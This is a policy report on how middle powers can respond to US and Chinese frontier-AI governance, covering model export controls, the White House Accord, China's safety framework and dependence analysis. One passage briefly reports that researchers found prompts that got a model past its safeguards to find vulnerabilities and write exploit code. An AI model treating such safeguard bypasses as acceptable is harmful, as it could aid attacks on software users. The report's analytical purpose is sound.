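# How middle powers respond to US and Chinese AI governance: adopting foreign self-regulation standards or building a security-linked regime

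## What the United States and China offer, and why other countries must choose

In this report, middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have advanced economies or wide influence. They do not lead the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but they can shape how people use and govern these systems. Typical examples are South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, India and Brazil. Some have their own developers, such as Mistral AI in France, but most of the strongest models that their firms, ministries and citizens use come from American or Chinese companies. The US and Chinese governments have considerable influence over how those companies build, test and sell their models.

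Researchers and officials use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Between June and September 2026, the United States and China each set out new positions on how to govern these models, and in late September they agreed to hold talks about the dangers. Every other government must now decide how to respond to these foreign rules at home.

A middle power can choose between two kinds of instrument. A self-regulation standard is a set of commitments that AI developers write or sign themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. A security-linked regime is a body of national rules on AI whose triggers, authorities or penalties rest on national security. Examples of such rules are mandatory testing by a state body, a duty to report incidents, and export controls. The United States does not fit entirely under self-regulation, nor China entirely under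 security, and this causes some of a middle power's difficulty.

### How rules made in Washington and Beijing reach other countries

The United States can exert pressure most directly by restricting access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, that the company's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, would be subject to export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic disabled access worldwide and sent technical staff to discuss with the Commerce Department how to restore it. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an academic analysis from Fudan University in China, gives this account based on reporting by Axios and Reuters. According to Reuters, the department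 feared that military or intelligence users in countries like China and Russia would obtain the models. A bank in Toronto or a ministry in Seoul that had built systems on either model would also have lost access, though neither Canada nor South Korea had any part in the decision.

Countries also extend their rules abroad through chips and cloud services. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to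 steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The rules target China, but they also affect other countries, because customers in China can rent chips in data centres elsewhere, and the operators then have to know who is renting.

Chinese rules travel mostly through technical standards and through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about the previous version of China's main AI safety framework, argued that Chinese standards would have effects around the world because China develops so much AI. If a standard governs which training data a developer may use and which tests a model must pass before release, a company in Jakarta or São Paulo that downloads the model gets the result of those choices even if it has never read the standard. The US administration is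 weighing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If the rule goes ahead, foreign suppliers to those companies could well be asked whether they use Chinese models too.

### The American model

The current American position rests on an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June 2026 and on an accord that six companies signed in September.

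President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers may ask whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump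 signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The benchmark is secret and measures only hacking ability, so a foreign regulator could not read the threshold in order to copy it, and a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens might never cross it. The order also gives allied governments no role. Fudan's analysts read the order and the June memorandum together as the beginning of tiered access to frontier models, in which countries in the inner circle would have to accept American technical standards, security requirements and information-sharing in return. This is an inference, because the order mentions only secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access, and it neither invites nor excludes foreign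 partners. Still, the US government sees a covered model first, followed by trusted partners, and a foreign government has to wait unless it is among those partners or has made its own arrangement with the developer.

It is also unclear which American agency foreign officials should contact. Several middle powers have an AI safety or security institute, a state body that tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the civilian standards agency NIST, which has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June order gives NIST only an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the new access scheme will connect to the Center's testing or run alongside it.

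Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers the use of AI by the military and the intelligence services. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and assurance imposes the strictest requirements. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to one year. According to the Fudan analysis, which cites the Council on Foreign Relations, this clause arose from a dispute in which Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use"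 of its models and insisted on limits concerning autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on a technology that the US government neither designed nor can replicate. Most middle powers are similarly dependent, but have less money to spend and no legal authority over the supplier. This difference showed in June, when Trump told his agencies on the 5th to make sure that no supplier could switch off their AI. On 12 June, his Commerce Secretary sent the letter after which a supplier switched off two models for customers around the world.

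In NSPM-11, Trump also directs the intelligence services to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, their uses, and "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security, economic security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must then work out how to share the findings with allies and partners. The text does not limit the collection to adversaries, so a strict testing law in a friendly country could in principle be included in such an analysis, although there is no public sign that one has been.

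The third piece is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its title reflects a change in official vocabulary more than a claim about what the systems can do. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), though the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition.

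Trump signed the one-page accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, as did Jeff Bezos and two executives of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

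- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and how well it is aligned, during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
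- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

The accord carries no penalty for ignoring these commitments, so it is strictly a self-regulation standard. Trump himself called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company hires its own examiner, and the signatories are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The scheme had no dates until December. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House said that they would form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of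 AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A government that adopted the accord in early December would therefore have had no audit to examine.

The accord may still gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's lawyers argue that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face claims of unfair or deceptive practice, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it is a listed company and its public promise proves materially misleading. Customers may write the four layers into contracts, insurers and courts may come to treat them as the standard of ordinary care, and legislators may copy them; the accord itself leaves room for later codification. It also calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four layers, which on its face includes developers in Paris or Seoul that were not asked to sign. But the enforcement the lawyers describe depends on American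 agencies, American courts and private contracts, so a middle power that simply pointed its own firms to the accord would control none of it.

Security officials are also involved in the voluntary part. The head of a signals intelligence service decides which models count as covered, and in October Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The June export control, by contrast, was binding from the start. In practice, the United States lets developers regulate themselves at home but applies a security-linked regime at the border.

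### The Chinese model

China's central document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. It drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), is on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Like the earlier versions, Framework 3.0 classifies risks, sets out technical measures for each, and then adds governance measures.

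The framework is not a law. The Carnegie Endowment called the previous version non-binding and valued it as a preview of future standards and possibly regulations. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, gives the fullest description of how the third version works in practice. It describes a four-step process in which the framework, written with the help of 26 institutions, informs national standards, the standards inform detailed rules for each industry, and companies use those rules to grade their own risks on a five-level scale.

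AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are an example. An appendix to the framework has companies give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, get a person to approve high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials and clear up leftover processes when they retire it. China had already published a national standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, before the framework set out the rest of the life cycle. So the four steps don't always happen in order, and a standard can come first.

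In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's site, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies lists China's checks on AI as self-assessment by the company, verification by a third party, and review and spot checks by the regulator. The White House Accord also starts with the company and then an outsider, but its top level of oversight is a committee of the firm's own directors rather than the state. It is harder to tell how well the Chinese checks work. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, concedes that there are still gaps in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

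The American and Chinese approaches differ more in content than in mechanism. According to OhmyNews, China's Framework 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks that concern American lawmakers, but also many others: illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, cognitive warfare, "information cocoons" in which personalised feeds isolate users, damage to cultural diversity, a widening gap in access to AI, and pressure on carbon targets. Clause 2.1.4(c) classifies supply chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

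The Korean paper presents these as items missing from American documents, which seems right for most of the list, but two need qualification. Trump's memorandum does call for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", though it means America's own supply. It also treats the politics of a model's output as a national concern, forbidding the security services to develop or use AI that censors speech or embeds ideological bias. Both governments therefore regard what a model tells people as a matter of state, though they want opposite things from it.

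Chinese security officials, like the standards committee, take a broad view of risk. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six dangers in an essay summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*. The first is the threat to political security from deepfakes and AI-generated rumours. Others include automated cyberattacks, for which he names the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and data leaks by Chinese users of foreign AI products. He also lists the technology controls and entity lists of "relevant countries" as a danger.

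This makes the framework awkward for a middle power to adopt in full. Its rules for agents are more specific than anything in the accord, and a Canadian regulator could use them immediately with few changes. Its language about not having to take sides will also appeal to many governments. But a US ally that adopted the full text would be listing US export policy as an AI hazard and accepting a duty to protect a state ideology that it does not have.

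### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to hold a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and to set up a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both. The channel is so far little more than an intention. The White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). American policy has no ready definition of such incidents either. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or spilled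 data in AI systems, which would not obviously cover an AI agent that works properly and breaks into a hospital network in a third country.

Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

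The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and talked for about an hour. The meeting added one principle on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision an AI makes, and that such systems should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported more broadly that Xi had urged both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The wording that Global Times and Rediff carry from Xinhua does not mention military decisions. Until both governments publish the same wording, the military commitment can fairly be treated as Bessent's description of the conversation.

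The meeting produced little else in public. China's foreign ministry spoke of an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp*. A further American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day. The Korea Times had interpreted the November exchange promised in the fact sheet as this meeting. If that is right, the first scheduled round of the dialogue was a meeting between the two presidents, with AI as one of many topics.

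Neither arrangement gives other countries a seat or a right to learn what the two powers tell each other. If a Chinese or American system caused damage in Poland, the Polish government would have to learn of it from the developer, from one of the two powers as a courtesy, or from its own monitoring.

### Adopt, build or combine

Both powers are also signing up other governments. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories since its June 2026 summit, where Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were among ten newcomers. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in 2025 that Xi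 had promoted it as a body that could set governance rules. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Pax Silica mainly helps members with trade and supply, and the Chinese body has yet to write its rules, so joining either one does not settle domestic questions such as whether a hospital may use a given model.

To answer, it has three courses open to it.

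A middle power can accept a foreign self-regulation standard as good enough at home, perhaps by requiring public bodies to buy only from developers that follow the White House Accord. This is cheap and quick, and it gives developers no reason to hold a model back. But the government then depends on promises it cannot enforce, auditors the companies choose, and texts that the signatories or the White House can change without consulting it.

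A middle power can build its own security-linked regime, with a state body that tests models, a legal duty to report incidents, and authority to stop a dangerous deployment. This gives it information and powers that nobody else can withdraw. But the regime needs skilled testers and computing power, both scarce outside the United States and China, and developers may release their models there late or not at all.

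A middle power can also combine the two approaches by letting the foreign standard govern ordinary commercial use and keeping binding national rules for the smaller set of uses where a failure would threaten its security.

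## Measuring dependence and bargaining power

Which of these courses a country can take depends on what it would lose if a foreign company or government stopped supplying it, and on what it could withhold in return. A government can work out both before it drafts any rules. Most of the work is clerical, but it needs care because the people who can stop a service are often several steps removed from the office that uses it.

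### Listing what others could withdraw

The list starts with the AI services that ministries, hospitals, banks and grid operators say they would miss within a week. Officials then trace each service through four layers: the model, the cloud service that runs it, the chips in the data centre, and any data feed it relies on. The relevant facts differ by layer, but at each one officials ask who can cut it off, how fast, what would replace it, and how much capability the country would lose by switching.

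- A model's developer can withdraw it, and so can the government of the developer's home country, by ordering it to. A model that users reach over the internet can disappear in hours. A downloaded open-weight model keeps working on a domestic server, although its developer may never publish another version. Officials can measure the loss by running a few hundred of their own tasks, such as real tax queries, on both the current model and the replacement.
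- With a cloud service, the slow part is copying the data out and getting other software to read it. Officials should also ask who else can see the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that US-headquartered companies store abroad, and a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that this kind of foreign legal claim threatens Canada's control of its own data, according to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London.
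- Installed chips keep running after deliveries stop, so the country has until breakdowns and rising demand use up its spare capacity. Foreign law may also limit what the owner can do with the chips after buying them.
- The supplier of a data feed, such as satellite images, can delay it or lower its quality as well as stop it, and users may take a while to notice.

For each entry, officials record how long the service would last after the supplier decided to stop, counting any notice and stock, and how long a replacement would take to come into use. If the replacement would take longer, the difference is the gap, the number of days the country would go without the service.

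### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the best evidence so far on these questions for a frontier model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners in the company's Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Secretary's letter ordering the suspension arrived. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

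The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company cut off American customers too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

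Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had told industry in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about a few named countries to restrict all foreigners. According to the Harvard essay, a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code, though the department would probably answer that a rival could train its own model on enough of the replies. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and a week later the department withdrew the controls. An importing country should therefore assume that an order like this takes effect long before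 any court rules on it.

The motive for the order was a possible hole in Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it says the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the department cut off access worldwide over something users could already do with other products, and no foreign government could have predicted the order by studying the model's capabilities.

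On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations but was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Some Indian companies had gained early access through Project Glasswing only days before the order, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*.

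Accounts conflict on how much users abroad lost. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), published on 15 June by the Dutch technology news site IO+, judged the immediate economic damage in Europe limited, because the models had only just come out and probably no company had built its business on them. Two weeks later the same site's *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) described severe disruption to European research and reported a warning from the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, that the "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences. The first account is easier to believe, because the models had been on sale for three days and older ones such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed available, as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* noted. Some firms that had not chosen Fable may still have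 been disrupted, since software that automatically adopts a supplier's newest model could have switched to it, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would have done much more harm.

Users also got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The testing gave the UK government knowledge of the model but no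 say in whether it stayed on sale.

A government can also keep a model from foreign users by asking the developer to limit its release. That same June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Nobody abroad lost a service they already had, but they had to wait for one that American partners were using.

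### Starlink and Planet Labs

Suppliers of other commercial services have also cut off or restricted customers, sometimes without any legal order. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since 2022. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered engineers that same month to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive. SpaceX disputed the report. If it is right, one executive made the decision, and even a perfect agreement with Washington would not have prevented it.

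Planet Labs, an American company, sells satellite images to governments, newsrooms and aid groups. According to Reuters, it delayed its images of the region during the war with Iran in spring 2026, then withheld them until further notice after a request from the US government. Some of its customers had no part in the war. So the column for "who can cut it off" has to include a company's owner and any government whose requests the company is likely to grant.

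### A dependence table for an imaginary country

Estmark is an invented US ally with good universities, one domestic AI developer, a state data centre full of American chips, and a company that makes optical coatings for chip-making machines. Its officials might fill in the table as follows. All the figures are made up.

| Layer and use | Who can stop it | How long it lasts after that | Replacement and time needed | Gap | Loss with the replacement |
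|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that checks tax returns | American developer; US government | 0 days | Older model from another supplier, 4 days | 4 days | Correct results fall from 92% to 85% |
| Cloud service holding hospital records | American cloud company; US government | 0 days | State data centre, 150 days | 150 days | None once the records have moved |
| New chips for the state data centre | Chip maker; US government | 200 days of spare capacity | Less advanced chips, 380 days | 180 days | Training a model takes twice as long |
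| Satellite images for flood warnings | American image company, alone or at its government's request | 0 days | European supplier, 12 days | 12 days | One image every three days instead of daily |
| Domestic language model for ministries | Nobody, for the copy in use | No limit | None needed | 0 days | Falls behind once chips run short |

If all the suppliers stopped for 18 days, as long as the Fable controls lasted, the tax office would lose four days and then work with a weaker model. If it never got the better model back, it would make 70,000 more errors a year on a million returns. The flood service would lose 12 days, and the data centre would not be affected. The hospitals would go without their records for all 18 days, so Estmark should spend money there first, perhaps on a nightly copy of the records in the state data centre. The chips have the longest gap, but it begins only after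 200 days, which leaves time to negotiate.

The table also shows that Estmark's suppliers are less varied than the list suggests. If the tax office's replacement model is also American, a single US government decision could cut off both models, and the four-day gap would become much longer. Grouping the entries by the government that could cut them off is therefore also useful.

### What a country can withhold or offer

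Officials need a separate list to measure bargaining power. For each thing the country supplies, they ask who needs it, how soon those buyers would be affected by its absence, what they would buy instead, and what the country would lose by withholding it. The clearest case in the Chatham House analysis is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's memory chips give it a similar position.

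These assets take time to exert pressure. If Estmark's coatings company stopped exporting, a machine maker with nine months of stock could carry on until it ran out, whereas the Fable suspension lasted 18 days. The coatings would therefore be of little use during such an emergency, and Estmark would do better to use them beforehand to negotiate written terms on access. Chatham House recommends such agreements with AI companies, to guarantee long-term access, and between governments, to specify when either side may suspend the arrangement.

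Agreements between governments matter more than contracts with companies, because a contract with Anthropic would not have bound the Commerce Department in June. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that Europe cannot build models to compete with Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Only the trade threats would put pressure on the US government. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, responding to the same shutdown, calls for Europe to develop and run its own capable models, since others can shut off American ones at any time. They disagree partly about timing, because contracts could help within a year or two, while building models would take longer and cost far more, with no guarantee of catching up.

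Chatham House takes a middle position on what sovereignty can mean here. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests, and finds full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains are too entangled. Its researchers read national strategies and interviewed people building sovereign AI in several middle powers. They propose four routes:

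- specialise, by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has;
- align, by committing to one superpower in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates did when it agreed to host an American data centre project;
- share, by pooling money, rules and bargaining with other countries;
- hedge, by mixing foreign suppliers and keeping national control only where it is essential, as Japan does.

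The June order was a hard test of alignment because it made no exception for allies and treated Emirati users the same as Chinese ones. Chatham House had described alignment as a bet that the superpower would remain willing to provide access. A country that hedged would have fared better, provided its second supplier was outside American jurisdiction or its fallback was an older model the order did not cover. But hedging is the most demanding approach to run, because somebody has to keep several incompatible systems working together, and using both Chinese and American suppliers may make both governments suspicious.

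### Technological swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more optimistic account of countries caught between the two powers. A technological swing state has substantial technical and political capacity but cannot force rules on others, and it keeps enough flexibility to work with both sides. Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, lists several attributes, which a country need not have all at once:

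- strong research, companies and skilled people;
- a position in critical supply chains;
- control of infrastructure such as submarine cables, satellites or data centres;
- influence in the forums that write standards and rules.

Tran argues that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its outputs, and rival powers cannot verify each other's claims about their systems, so trust shifts to certificates, audits and disclosure rules, which a capable country trusted by both sides can supply. Tran illustrates this with three cases. South Korea delays and hedges, winning temporary American waivers for its chip factories in China. Singapore aligns selectively, one task at a time, and offers audit and governance frameworks that companies from different blocs can use. India reframes the debate, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to push development and inclusion up the AI agenda.

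Tran's method limits what these cases can prove. Tran uses terms from network theory but does not measure any network, and traces the three cases through documents and events. Tran states that the paper does not offer a full causal theory and that the governments may not have acted on a deliberate strategy. Tran also presents all three countries as successes. A comparison with a country that had the same attributes but gained nothing would better test whether the attributes produce the leverage.

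Events since then also count against part of Tran's account. Tran treats South Korea's favoured status under the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as partial protection, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Tran also counts Singapore's concentration of data centres as a source of power, but it made Singapore an obvious place for Chinese customers to rent chips. Under the November rule, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

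### Equal skill, different choices

Singapore and the United Kingdom ranked third and fourth on the 2024 Global AI Index, which scores 83 countries on how they use AI, innovate and invest, but they now face different decisions. A Singaporean company that wants a large stock of advanced chips needs a licence, while a buyer headquartered in the United States may qualify for an exemption, subject to reporting. Singapore can therefore get chips more easily by letting American companies own the data centres, or keep ownership at home and depend on licences. The UK, which is not on the list of five, does not face this choice. If it imposed mandatory testing on American developers, its main concern would be late releases, whereas Singapore would also have to consider the effect on its licence applications.

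Their skills also give them little they could withhold. Britain once had a stronger asset in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss. An index of talent and investment includes the researchers who still work in London, but an American company makes the decisions about their most important models.

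### Counting control that isn't there

Counting the data centres on a country's soil can easily overstate its independence. The country supplies the land, electricity and perhaps the operator, but American law may still apply to the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies, or companies from certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner needs permission from Washington. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence,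 according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity. It made the same kind of reversal in the Fable letter, so a country's table can go out of date even if nothing in the country changes. Officials who wrote "no licence needed" for their data centres in October would have had to correct the entry in November.

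The other common mistake is to assume that a domestic model has no foreign dependency. Estmark's table gives the ministries' language model a gap of zero, which is correct for the version they use today. But the developer trained it on American chips and will need more of them for the next version. Saudi Arabia has a similar problem with China. Its state-owned company HUMAIN invests in Arabic-language models, and Huawei Cloud supports the government's use of cloud services. Models that start from foreign open weights also depend on commercial companies continuing to release them, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the Fable order that nobody should count on that. Estmark's officials should therefore give the domestic model two rows, one for running the current version and one for training its successor, and copy the chip figures into the second.

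## Adopting a foreign self-regulation standard

Once a government knows which foreign services it depends on, it can assess whether the rules their suppliers already follow are adequate at home. Estmark has few officials to write or enforce its own rules, and it could adopt a standard such as the White House Accord in several ways. The method it chooses determines what its officials can later demand, and from whom.

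### Ways to import a standard

The easiest way to adopt a foreign standard is to cite it in national guidance. Estmark's digital ministry could advise firms to choose models whose developers have signed the accord. This would give the ministry no power over the developers, and its influence over the firms would depend on who issues the advice. Banks have good reason to follow advice from the supervisor that licenses them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates that is formally advisory, although a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Advice can sometimes work without such a threat. According to an expert interviewed for the paper, Chile's consumer agency recommended transparency about AI, and chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify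 themselves as machines, even though industry resisted at first.

A purchasing condition gives the state a contract it can enforce. Estmark's tax office could refuse to buy a model unless the seller hands over the developer's latest external audit, reports serious failures within a set time and repeats its tests after every major update. But the seller owes these things only to the offices that buy from it. The seller may also be a local software company reselling an American model, with no way of making the developer produce an audit. If the audit never arrives, the tax office can cancel the contract, but it must then go back to its older model and accept 70,000 extra errors a year. The condition therefore works best when it asks for evidence the developer already prepares for larger customers.

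Estmark could also recognise foreign test results, which would spare it the cost of a laboratory. It could then demand a report or certificate from whoever brings the model to market, but it could not make a developer submit to a test. Even the UK's AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to give it, because it has no statutory mandate. METR and Apollo Research, two private organisations that test frontier models before release, also rely on voluntary access, which evaluators say varies and lasts days rather than weeks. Estmark would have to decide for itself what counts as a pass, since Schwab and colleagues found that most official documents name a test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure. It could not use the American cyber benchmark, which is classified.

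Dubai's international financial centre has gone further than most in setting up recognition. Its data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems and can withdraw accreditation from a certifier whose work is poor. If Estmark did the same with a foreign auditor, at least one party would have to answer its questions.

A state that signs an agreement with the company that builds a model can demand whatever the company has agreed to, such as early access for testing or prompt notice of incidents, for as long as the agreement lasts. The UK, Japan and Canada all test models under such agreements. Getting developers to sign is difficult. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

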